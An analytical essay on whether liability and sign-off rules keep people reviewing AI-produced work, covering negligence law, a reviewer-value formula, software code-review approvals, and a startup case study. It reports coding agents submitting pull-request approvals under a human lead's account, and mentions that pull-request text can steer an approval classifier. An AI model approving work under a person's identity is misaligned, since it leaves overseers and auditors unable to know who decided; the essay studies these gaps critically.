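# Do liability and sign-off rules, rather than AI capability, keep people in the review loop?

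## What a sign-off does, and how to tell why a person is still there

A sign-off is a named person's recorded approval, which a piece of work must have before it takes effect. Engineers seal the drawings for a bridge, auditors sign an opinion on a company's accounts, radiologists sign mammogram readings, and in many software teams a second programmer has to approve a change before it is added to the product. The signer checks for mistakes and also becomes the person a client, a court or a licensing board can pursue if a mistake gets through.

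When people did all the work and all the checking, there was little reason to separate the two. AI systems now write code, draft legal filings and read scans, and they can do much of the checking too, yet a person still signs. The obvious explanation is that the systems aren't good enough. Another is liability, the legal duty to pay for, or be punished for, harm that results. In *Someone still has to sign it*, published in August 2026, the software developer Randall wrote that coding agents can take a real task from the queue, make the change and answer review comments, and that the technology is no longer the barrier. On this view, someone answerable still has to vouch for the change before it ships.

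Randall is judging one trade from personal experience. Applied to other trades, the claim is that law, professional rules and insurance keep a person in the review loop, and would still do so if the AI made no more mistakes than the person does. There are two rival explanations: AI may still miss too much, or it may miss very little but nobody can establish that cheaply, so people keep checking because they have no good grounds to stop. A better model would remove the need for a reviewer in the first case, and a cheaper way of measuring the model would do so in the second. If the reviewer is there to be answerable, neither will help until somebody changes the rules.

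### Catching errors and answering for them

*Humans in the Loop*, by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists nine reasons why a policymaker might want a person involved in an automated decision. Some have little to do with accuracy, such as slowing the process down, protecting the dignity of the people affected, or preserving jobs. The paper lists correcting errors and being accountable as separate reasons.

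Michigan's unemployment agency shows how useful human reviewers can be for correcting errors. Its automated system, MIDAS, flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds when they didn't answer. A later audit found that 93% of the fraud findings made without a human were wrong, compared with 44% of those made with a human reviewer. The comparison wasn't controlled, so the cases that reached a person may have differed from the rest, and a 44% error rate is poor for a reviewer. Still, after a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud finding.

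A person can serve as the one held accountable without catching any errors. Crootof and colleagues accept that it can be fair to hold someone responsible who has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. But they point out that if the law places liability on whoever was involved at the moment of harm, system designers benefit from having a person there even when that person cannot affect the outcome.

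Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gave this position its name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a system they could not really control, which protects the system. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, but within a fortnight a newspaper was blaming human error on its front page. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse, but objects that attention stopped with them.

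The same pattern followed in Arizona in 2018, after a self-driving Uber car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed a pedestrian. Htin recounts in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that Uber reached a civil settlement with the family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver had been streaming a television show and bore some of the blame, but the job was to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, which people do badly. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues more generally that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and warns that UK and EU law may end up scapegoating the human.

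### How a signature creates exposure

Most claims against a signer would be for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* summarises the state's rule as making everyone responsible for injuries that their "want of ordinary care or skill" causes. Courts usually judge a professional by what a competent member of the profession would have done. A signature makes the claim easier to bring because it identifies who had the duty to review the work and records that they approved it.

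Courts sometimes express reasonable care as the Learned Hand formula: a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Htin objects that B can be impossible to determine with AI, which is a legal version of the "nobody can tell cheaply" explanation. If a hospital buys a tool because it sees patterns in a scan that no doctor can see, a doctor can't verify its output by looking at the scan.

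An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, so the injured party will often sue the firm, which has more money. The employee may also be liable. A licensing board, however, disciplines the individual, and neither an employer nor an insurer can serve a suspension for them.

Product liability can hold the maker responsible even when someone else signed off. The claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, only a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies this to software, for products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the maker rebuts the presumption.

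Two of its articles bear directly on reviewers. Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission does not reduce what the maker owes the injured person. The maker of a defective diagnostic tool therefore can't reduce a patient's claim by blaming the doctor who missed the same tumour, though it may try to recover part of the money from the doctor under national law. Article 15 rules out contract terms that limit liability towards the injured person. *Humans Outside the Loop* describes such limits as one of the devices that distance the companies that create AI from the harm it does.

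The directive has a narrow reach, however. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (full text, September 2024) treats AI providers as manufacturers and includes cloud software. It excludes services as such, and neither pure economic loss nor discrimination triggers liability by itself. The directive can therefore cover a missed tumour, but it will mostly not cover a wrongly refused loan or misstated accounts, which depend mainly on older rules on negligence, contract and professional duty.

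In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not avoid liability by arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have reached the same result without it.

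The defences that remain matter more here. A defendant may still contest causation and foreseeability, and present evidence of any other person's comparative fault. A defendant could use foreseeability to revive part of the banned argument because, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) observes, autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresee. A reviewer who signed is also an obvious "other person", so a developer who can no longer blame the model can still blame the customer's reviewer. The reviewer's own employer gains much less from blaming the reviewer, since the reviewer's carelessness will usually count as the employer's.

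### What a reviewer is worth

The two jobs fit into one inequality. A reviewer is worth keeping when

**e × d × L + S > c**

Here e is the chance that an item contains an error, d is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, L is the loss from each uncaught error, and c is the cost of reviewing one item. S is the value of having an accountable signer at all, which could be a penalty avoided or a licence or insurance policy kept in force. Damages that a firm pays whenever an error goes uncaught belong in L, so including them in S would count them twice.

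Human sign-off can also lead to lighter regulation. In the United States, software that supports a health professional's decision, and lets that professional review the basis for its advice, can avoid needing approval as a medical device. Crootof and colleagues cite Duke University's Sepsis Watch, whose developers worked with regulators to make sure it qualified for this exemption.

Suppose one item in 500 contains an error, the reviewer catches 30% of errors, an uncaught error costs $2,000, and a review costs $10. Catching errors is then worth 1/500 × 0.3 × $2,000, or $1.20 per item, so the reviewer stays only if S exceeds $8.80. Even catching every error would be worth only $4 per item. If S were zero, the review would be justified only if errors rose to about one in 60, or the loss per error to about $16,700.

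If $2,000 is the whole loss to everyone, the Learned Hand formula wouldn't require this review either, because a $10 precaution saves only $1.20. The reason to spend the other $8.80 has to come from something more specific than the general duty of care, such as a statute, a licence condition, a contract or an insurer. But suppose the true loss is $50,000 and outsiders bear $48,000 of it. Once liability moves the full amount onto the firm, catching errors is worth $30 per item and the review pays for itself. Liability can therefore keep a reviewer either through L, which rewards catching errors, or through S, which may reward only the reviewer's presence.

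That difference leads to rubber stamps, which are sign-offs given without a check that could have changed the outcome. In the formula, d is near zero and S is large. If a glance and a click cost 50 cents and still earn the whole of S, the firm in the example does $8.30 better per item than with the $10 review. Only a rule that makes S depend on real checking changes this calculation, for instance by punishing people who sign work they haven't read.

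Better AI may push in the same direction. Randall, the source of the one-in-500 figure, argues that reviewers who find a fault in every twentieth change stay alert, while those who see 499 clean changes come to expect the next one to be clean. Randall offers no measurements, but experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong, are relevant. If d were 0.6 at one error in 20 changes and fell to 0.3 at one in 500, the error rate would fall by a factor of 25, and the value of catching errors would fall by a factor of 50, from $60 to $1.20.

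Doubt about the AI affects the calculation through e, the error rate. A firm that knows only that the rate is between one in 500 and one in 50 might sensibly plan for one in 50. At that rate, the reviewer's checking is worth $12, which is enough to keep the reviewer even if the signature adds no value. To rule out rates above one in 500 with 95% confidence, the firm would need to check about 1,500 items in a row without finding an error, using a method that misses none.

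The formula leaves out some things that matter. It treats every error as separate, whereas an AI agent may build further actions on a bad one. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, include this. Their cost per action, when a share a of actions goes unreviewed, is

**T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)**

where h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action and β measures how far errors spread. Their reviewer catches everything. With the $4 of expected harm from the example and a β of 1.5, the cheapest policy is to review half the items, where the simpler formula would review none. Darapaneni and colleagues treat legal duties to review as a separate constraint, whose "shadow price" is the saving that the organisation forgoes by complying. In the first example that is $8.80 an item. They also concede that nobody has estimated the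 parameters, and the same goes for most of the letters above. The formula is better at showing what an explanation has to assume than at producing a number.

The formula also omits the signer's personal risk. S goes to the organisation, while the signer, as Randall puts it, carries the blame if the change breaks and gets nothing if it doesn't. A signature can therefore benefit the firm even when signing is a terrible choice for the person. Another omission is the harm done when a reviewer overrules a correct output.

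### Telling the explanations apart

If a person still reviews the work where AI already performs as well as they do, the AI's errors alone can't be the reason. This test isn't conclusive, though, because a person and an AI that make different mistakes may catch more errors together than either does alone, in which case the reviewer still improves the results.

Stronger evidence comes from places where the rule changes but the software and its error rate stay the same. If the reviewer is removed once the signature becomes optional, the sign-off rule was keeping them there. Such cases are hard to find, since lawmakers may relax a rule because they have heard that the software improved.

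One test of that possibility is whether rules change once capability improves. If regulators drop a signature requirement soon after good trial results, the rule was mostly a delayed judgement about capability, and liability was only the immediate cause. If the requirement is still there many years later, something else is sustaining it, perhaps the wish to hold someone accountable, a profession guarding its work, or both. As a possible sign of such guarding, Crootof and colleagues find it predictable that the American Medical Association prefers to speak of "augmented" intelligence.

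None of this shows whether the person who stays is really checking. Time per item puts a rough upper limit on how much checking was possible, since a reviewer can't read a long document in four seconds. The override rate, the share of machine outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, is harder to interpret because a rate near zero could mean either an excellent machine or an inattentive reviewer. The best measure is the number of errors caught, but using it requires somebody to know where the errors are. Airport security solves this by planting known defects among the items to be screened, which Randall considers effective but hostile to staff.

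Such figures are scarce. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications and found that writers mention human oversight without saying who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule. The review also found no shared measures of oversight.

A reviewer's authority to overrule matters as much as their attention. Reviewers who would lose their jobs by saying no have little authority, even if they have it on paper. They can spend ten minutes on an item, find a real fault and still approve it. Randall expects sign-off to fall increasingly to the people with the least standing to refuse it.

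## Required approvals for software changes

Programmers don't need a licence that a board could revoke if they approved a bad change. Most companies set their own rules for who approves what and can change them quickly. Several did so in 2026, which makes software a good place to see what keeps a reviewer in the loop when few external rules require one.

### From pull request to merge

A software team usually builds what it ships from one main copy of the code, called the main branch. A developer or AI agent makes a change on a separate copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the main branch. The team holds the change for checks and approval before merging it.

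Opening the pull request starts the automated checks, known as continuous integration or CI. They build the program, run its tests and look for known kinds of mistake. A reviewer then reads the changed lines, asks for corrections and approves the change when satisfied. Many codebases also contain a file named CODEOWNERS, which assigns each part of the code to a person or team. If the project requires their approval, a developer working on search can't change the payment code until someone from payments agrees.

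Branch protection enforces these steps. An administrator sets conditions for merging into the main branch, for example that every check passes, that one other person approves, and that code owners approve changes to their files. GitHub, where many teams keep their code, blocks the merge until the conditions are met. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells teams in its training course to require a code owner's approval before they bring AI into review.

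Branch protection can establish that an authorised account approved the change, but not that anybody read the change or that a person was using the account. At the startup Bashi AI, for example, an AI agent gave approvals under a person's name.

None of the coding agents that Randall described in August 2026 merged their own changes. Neither GitHub's agent nor the developer who assigned it a task could approve the resulting pull request. Randall first took this as a sign that the tools were immature, but came to see it as a built-in form of segregation of duties, the rule that nobody approves their own work. The settings around the agents imposed this limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs with its user's credentials and can run a merge command as it would any other.

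### What the standards require

Companies that sell software to other businesses often have to show that they control changes to it. Many do so with a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses the company against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. According to Randall, criterion CC8.1 requires the company to authorise, design, test, approve and implement changes to meet its objectives. The criterion is accompanied by "points of focus", which are non-binding guidance, though auditors tend to build their tests around them. A revision in October 2022 added segregation of duties to that guidance. ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, has similar controls.

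Neither of them requires a second human reader. The secure development framework from NIST, the US standards agency, explicitly lets an organisation use human code review, automated code analysis or both, as Augment Code, a seller of AI coding tools, points out.

So the company decides how to meet the criterion, and the auditor checks whether it did what it said it would. If the company's written procedure requires two approvals for every change, merging with one is a failure, even though the company could have set a different rule. This probably explains why many engineers think the second approval is a legal requirement.

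Randall thinks an auditor would want one thing from a person, which is a record showing a named identity on the change and a different one on the approval. Agents that merge code under a shared account, with nobody answerable, would fail this requirement, but a person can meet it without reading the code. Standards for avionics, medical devices and cars are stricter. They require a trail from each requirement through the code to its test, with a responsible engineer named at each step. Randall expects AI to fit these standards much less easily, but acknowledges having no experience with them.

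Liability matters more through the cost of failure. Several AI vendors will defend customers against claims that generated code copies others' work, but according to Randall, none will pay for the damage when the code is wrong, so the company that ships it bears the loss. If a change takes an online shop down, the shop loses sales that day even if nobody sues. In the earlier formula, this loss belongs in L, while S, the value of the signature itself, comes mostly from customers and their auditors.

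### Amazon after its outages

Amazon's shop failed for about six hours in March 2026, and customers couldn't check out or see prices. It was one of four serious incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The Financial Times then reported on an internal email from Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the shop's systems. In The Decoder's account, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off on all AI-assisted changes.

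Amazon disputes both the reported cause of the incidents and the reported approval rule. In a correction that Last Week in AWS dates to 11 March (*2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*), Amazon wrote that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It said that in that incident an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and it blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread further than it should have. It called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that the company specifically denied the senior sign-off rule.

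The press reports did rest on internal documents. Roytburg recounts that the Financial Times saw two versions of a briefing for the meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but the later one didn't. CNBC reported that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day reset covering 335 critical systems, with more documentation and two reviews for every change.

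These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A rule requiring two reviews for any change to a critical system would slow down AI-assisted work without being specific to AI, and Amazon's denial could be read as covering only AI-specific rules. I can't see how to settle this from outside the company, and it may not matter much here.

Neither account involves a regulator, an auditor or a lawsuit. If Amazon did add reviewers, it added them because errors were costing it sales.

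### Letting AI approve

Dependabot and Renovate are bots that open pull requests to update the outside libraries a program uses, and many teams have long let these merge automatically, unread, once the tests pass. Randall argues that accountability moved to the person who decided once, in a configuration file, that passing tests were enough. Human approval had added little anyway, because nobody was reading the updates before approving them.

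By May 2026 at least one company had extended the idea to ordinary code. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes a script that sorts pull requests by risk. High-risk changes need approval from a person other than the author, while Claude's approval is enough for the rest. Changes to the script count as high-risk, so nobody can loosen the criteria without another person's approval.

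On 1 September, GitHub made approvals by its AI assistant, Copilot, a standard feature. These approvals count toward the number a codebase requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default. Administrators can block it across a whole enterprise or allow it only for certain file paths, and new code cancels Copilot's approval just as it cancels a person's.

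Anthropic moved in the same direction. In the spring, its *Code Review* documentation said that the tool's findings would neither approve nor block a pull request. In November, the company launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review, repair and approve changes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) compares the approving agent, Claude Approvals, to a smarter CODEOWNERS file.

A team using it writes a policy as a list of rules. Each rule covers certain files and sets whether Claude may approve changes to them and how many people must approve. Billing code might need two approvers and test files one. If several rules cover the same change, the strictest one applies. Rules can depend on facts, such as how many lines changed, or on a classifier, which is a model's answer to a question such as how risky the change is. Anthropic advises most customers to begin in an observe-only mode,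 which shows the policy's results without enforcing them.

Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* lists the ways a change can merge unseen. The policy can require zero people, in which case a bot's pull request can merge without any human having looked at it. The author can count as one of the required people, so a policy that requires one person may involve nobody else. Where GitHub's own rules require one approval, Claude's approval can satisfy them. Unless the policy requires a completed review before approval, Claude can also approve code that nothing has reviewed.

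Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, likes the design but not the permissive starter policy that Anthropic offers, under which only the author is needed once Claude's review passes. Anthropic always requires a person to approve changes to a short list of files, including the policy itself. The list leaves out files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which hold the instructions that coding agents follow, so an author could change how a team's agents behave with only Claude's approval. Anthropic also warns that text in a pull request can steer a classifier's answer. Mawer proposes letting classifiers add reviewers but never remove them, because wrongly adding the security team only wastes some time, while wrongly labeling a change routine lets it go in unread.

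The starter policy probably does not respect segregation of duties. If Claude writes the code, the developer who asked for it counts as the required person, and Claude approves, the record shows two identities. But Claude can't be held accountable, and the developer is vouching for their own request. GitHub's rule for its own agent, as Randall described it in August, was stricter.

Still, the order of events suggests that the standards weren't what kept most reviewers in place. The guidance under CC8.1 dates from 2022, but between the spring and autumn of 2026 the review tools went from commenting on changes to approving them, and some companies became more willing to rely on them. It's less clear how many companies will turn on the approval features, since GitHub's is in preview and Anthropic's is in beta.

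### The Claude Code team's figures

The most detailed account of a team working this way is *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026), which describes the Anthropic team that builds Claude Code, where Claude writes about 90% of the code. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, July 2026) reports that a version of Claude working through Slack "lands" 65% of the team's product-engineering pull requests.

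Before a pull request opens, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change from scratch. Then several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and a separate pass checks for security problems. Unresolved findings block the merge. A classifier rates the risk and requires zero, one or two human approvers. According to paddo (2026) in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, some files, including billing, the auto-updater and the CI configuration, always need a human approver, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. After the merge, Anthropic's staff use the new version first, with a switch that can turn the change off, and the public gets it gradually.

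The team wants most changes to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author, and with no rise in incidents or reverts (changes that undo earlier ones). From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

That is a good result, but the share of changes reverted is a rough measure of success. A team reverts a change when somebody notices the damage and undoing the change is the easiest fix. If the team writes a further fix instead, or switches the feature off, the original change still counts as a success. So does a change with a security hole that nobody has found. The share also falls if agents split the same work into smaller pull requests. The number of reverts can rise even as the share falls. If merges exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, the team was reverting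 20% more changes than before (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

There was no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the review process and how much from better models or tests. Anthropic also sells the tool, and it repeats both figures in its launch announcement for Claude Ship. The announcement offers eligible large customers at least $10,000 in credits, and a caption warns that the product may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

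Reverts also don't measure how well the team understands the code. Wang writes that code review is meant to spread knowledge of the code among colleagues as well as find faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in their head. That may be true of any large program, but a person who has never read the surrounding code is less able to judge a risky change when the classifier does send them one.

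### Should a person still read every change?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that mandatory human review is already obsolete for routine changes. Monperrus says that agents can now do everything review is for, and that human checks of AI-written code give no real assurance, can't keep pace, and have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits.

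Monperrus is most persuasive on how little human review achieved before AI, citing research at Microsoft which concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", at least not deep ones, and that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements. Developers at large firms spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and AI adds to the load. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported in March that code output per engineer had risen by 200% and that many pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) cites research in which reviewers who saw more AI-written pull requests approved 36.8% of them, up from 30.1%, and left 22% fewer comments. Better code could also explain this pattern, but experiments on vigilance give reason to suspect rubber-stamping.

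The claim that agents review better is weaker. Monperrus offers no new experiment and lists a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers among the research still to do. Much of the case rests on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. The best agents resolve more than 80% of its tasks, which means their changes pass the project's tests. In March 2026 the evaluation group METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, to judge AI-written changes that had passed those tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. The agents tested dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones would probably do better, and the tested agents had no chance to respond to criticism as a human contributor would. Still, the finding shows that a change can pass the tests without being good enough to merge.

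Newer evidence is less rigorous. paddo objects that every reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude, so all five may miss the same bugs. In September and October, paddo ran 51 reviews by other companies' models on changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 found a serious bug, such as a refund counted twice. However, 12 of those 29 reviews were of a single large pull request, some bugs were introduced after Claude's review, and about a quarter of all the second models' findings were wrong. Even with these limits, the results support adding a different model more than adding a person. People do sometimes catch important problems, though. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 on a case in which a human maintainer stopped a harmful change.

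Cost is a less decisive argument than Monperrus suggests. Anthropic's reviews averaged $15 to $25 in March, the same as 9 to 15 minutes of work by an engineer who costs $100 an hour. That is less than a careful read of a large change would cost, but more than a skim.

Another objection concerns responsibility rather than accuracy. In *The Final Bottleneck* (February 2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher argues that people have to understand what machines produce because machines can't carry responsibility. If people can't keep up, one answer is to slow the rate at which code comes in. His example is Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from anyone who isn't already trusted.

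Monperrus replies that automated tests and security scanners already block or release software without a named person being accountable for each decision. An AI reviewer could work the same way. But Monperrus makes an exception for regulated code "where a named human must bear legal accountability", and so concedes that in some cases the law will keep a person in the review process however good the agents get.

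Ronacher is right that a machine can't answer for a change, but that doesn't mean a person has to approve each one. A harmed customer will usually pursue the company anyway. Ronacher's own comparison with the textile industry supports this, because responsibility for bad cloth passed from the weaver to the factory once weaving moved into factories. The company needs someone who knows enough to decide well which changes can go in unread.

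Randall thinks, with low confidence, that accountability may shift to people approving the process that produces changes instead of the changes themselves. That approval, too, could fall to whoever is least able to refuse it. Claude Approvals already allows this, because anyone who can merge a policy file into the main branch can turn it on.

Approving a process also requires evidence that it works, which most teams would struggle to collect. Suppose one in 500 human-written changes causes a fault in production, and the AI process causes faults twice as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a team would need about 12,000 changes of each kind. At 200 of each a week, that would take more than a year, by which time the models will have changed. Anthropic makes enough changes to collect this evidence quickly, but a small company doesn't and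 may reasonably keep its reviewer for that reason alone.

### The Linux kernel's line

Every contribution to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, must carry a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's guidance on AI assistants forbids agents to add that line because only a human can legally make the certification, so a better model couldn't satisfy the rule either. The person submitting AI-assisted code has to review it, add their own line and take full responsibility for it.

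Unlike the approvals above, this certification comes from contributors, who sign for their own work, while maintainers decide separately whether to accept it. It mainly covers where the code came from, not whether it works, so even an agent that never wrote a bug would need a person to sign. A company can change its approval count in a settings file, but to remove the contributor's signature, the kernel's developers would have to find somebody else to make the legal promise. The rule secures that promise better than it secures review, because contributors can add the sign-off line to code they have never read.

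## A startup where an AI agent gave approvals under a person's name

Bashi AI, a London startup, makes software that reads a borrower's financial documents and drafts a credit memo for funds considering a loan. Its prospective clients wanted to know how it protected those documents, so in autumn 2026 it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. To give the auditor evidence, the company chose to require that every pull request be approved from an account other than the author's. The technical lead later assessed what these approvals could prove. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports that an AI agent had submitted many of them through the lead's own GitHub account.

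### Three engineers and a shared login

The engineering team consisted of Manji and two software engineers, who wrote and reviewed code. The lead ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some wrote code, one kept track of the work and ran the merges, and another reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals. They all used the lead's login because no agent had its own GitHub account. The engineers' agents likewise used the engineers' accounts.

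Between 21 July and 16 October 2026, the team merged 786 pull requests. Manji links 657 of them to agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author, and the other 428 came from the lead's account without one. Linking the second group to agents is an inference, but a well-supported one. Of 342 such pull requests with surviving transcripts of the agent sessions, 330 had been opened by an agent.

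For each merge, Manji used GitHub's records to check whether an account other than the author's had approved the exact revision before it was merged, and whether the required automated test had passed on that revision before the merge. The revision matters because an author can add code after an approval. Manji then searched about 2,200 session transcripts for commands that approve or merge, and matched each command to the event that followed it. A hand check of 30 matches found one mistake.

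Some merges had bypassed the rule, mostly before the company began enforcing it consistently on 3 October. From then until 16 October, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding routine updates by a dependency bot, met both conditions. An engineer's account had approved 192 of them. The other 71, or 27%, had been approved only from the lead's account, and an agent had submitted all of those approvals. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change itself also carried an agent's marker, so agents had worked on both the change and the approval in what looked like one person checking another's work.

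The pattern began on 28 September, when the team started working under the rule. Since then, the lead's account had approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and agents had submitted every approval.

### An account's approval and a person's decision

GitHub records the account, revision, time and outcome of each approval. Suppose a lead reads an engineer's pull request, decides it is sound and tells an agent to approve it with the lead's login. Now suppose the lead never opens the pull request, and the agent reads the code, finds nothing wrong and approves it with the same login. GitHub stores the same record in both cases because it receives the same command from the same account.

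At Bashi AI, Manji made some of the decisions and left others to agents with instructions to look for faults, but kept no record of which were which. The transcripts show that an agent sent the approval, but not whether the lead had read the change. Nobody can now establish whether a human decided on those 71 merges, so it would be wrong to say that no human did.

The agents may also have done useful checking. More than half of their approval commands ran a script that approved only if every automated check had passed, and an agent had looked at the code first. But the company wanted the approvals as evidence of a second person's judgment, and the approvals on these merges can't be that. Manji expects an auditor would think the technical lead had given them. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product.

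In the earlier formula, the startup still gets S, the value of having an accountable signer, as long as clients and auditors accept the approval at face value. The rule kept an approval step in the process, but a person may not have done the approving. It also left the lead answerable for decisions that an agent may have made. The term "moral crumple zone" doesn't quite fit the lead, who designed the arrangement and could have changed it. It would fit a junior engineer much better if their employer ran agents through their login.

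### When the engineers' review mattered

Manji also asked the two engineers how they reviewed, including whether they read and understood every changed line. One answered 3 out of 5 and the other 4. The first engineer also uses agents, which read the change, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings and decides what to post. So the 192 approvals from engineers' accounts don't prove unaided human review either, though this engineer describes a human decision behind them.

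Both engineers said their review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the changed lines. The first found a test that had passed the automated checks but failed in three out of five runs on the engineer's own machine. The second gave the example of trying boundary values, the inputs at the edge of what a program should accept. The second engineer also said review added little when it meant reading only the changed lines, "like a model would".

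The rule produced some approvals that involved almost no checking. GitHub cancelled an approval whenever someone changed the branch afterwards, which happened 106 times from 28 September. In 29 of those cases, the change only brought the branch up to date with the main branch. The first engineer called re-approving an unchanged set of lines "close to zero effort". Such an approval is fairly harmless if the first review was careful.

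In a more worrying case, the reviewer did find a problem. The first engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that a figure be fixed, since it would otherwise have passed as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through the lead's account without the fix.

### Recording who decided

Manji proposes that teams record who made a decision separately from which account acted on it. Each agent would get its own account, and only people would hold the credentials for approvals that count. On GitHub, though, the permission that lets an agent open a pull request also lets it submit a review, so the team would also list only people as code owners and require a code owner's approval. Agents could still review, but their approvals wouldn't satisfy this rule, and only people could change the rule.

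Any note of who decided would have to come through a channel that agents can't use, because an agent with the lead's login can write "approved on the lead's instructions" as easily as it can approve. Manji also wants teams to ask reviewers from time to time what they actually read, and to define what an approval means, for example that a person checked the agents' findings or read every line.

The account rules would show that a person approved the change, but not that they read it. Asking reviewers whether they did works only if they answer honestly. Most of the proposals are also untested. Three days after the study period ended, agents were still using the lead's account. The company plans to give the agents their own identity before the audit, and to tell the auditor about the approvals that agents submitted.

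The study covers one small firm, and full enforcement was in place for only two of the twelve weeks. The firm's technical lead did the study, chose which incidents to record, and manages both engineers who answered the questions. There were no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so agents may have submitted some of their approvals as well. Still, an outsider would have struggled to get any transcripts, and a technical lead with an audit coming had little reason to exaggerate the main finding.

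### Reviews of agents' changes in public projects

Larger studies count reviews in public GitHub projects but have no data on what happened on anyone's machine. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents. It found no recorded review on 61%, review only by other agents on 23%, and visible human involvement on 16%.

Human-written changes often get no visible review either. In projects that had both kinds, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. These figures may understate review, because Duma and colleagues had to count a silent approval as no review. The type of involvement differed more. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human changes.

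People may also be reviewing more of agents' changes than they did at first. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues traced pull requests in 2,860 projects. The share of agents' changes that merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate for human changes.

Whether that review was independent depends on who counts as the author. On average across the projects, the person who started the agent was the only person involved in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, and somebody else was involved in another 25.4%. If the agent is the author, the person who started it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' changes had independent review, against 48% of human changes. If the agent is a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and the figure falls to 25.4%. Segregation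 of duties depends on the same choice. Treating the agent as a tool seems to me the better rule for assigning responsibility, because the person who asked for a change has a stake in getting it merged.

Agarwal and colleagues think projects decide what to review based on risk, because projects that skipped reviews did so far more often for agents' tests than for agents' bug fixes. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It looked at agents' changes to both a program and the files that control how it is installed and run, where a mistake could be serious. Between 43% and 56% of these changes merged without external review, in a median of under 31 minutes.

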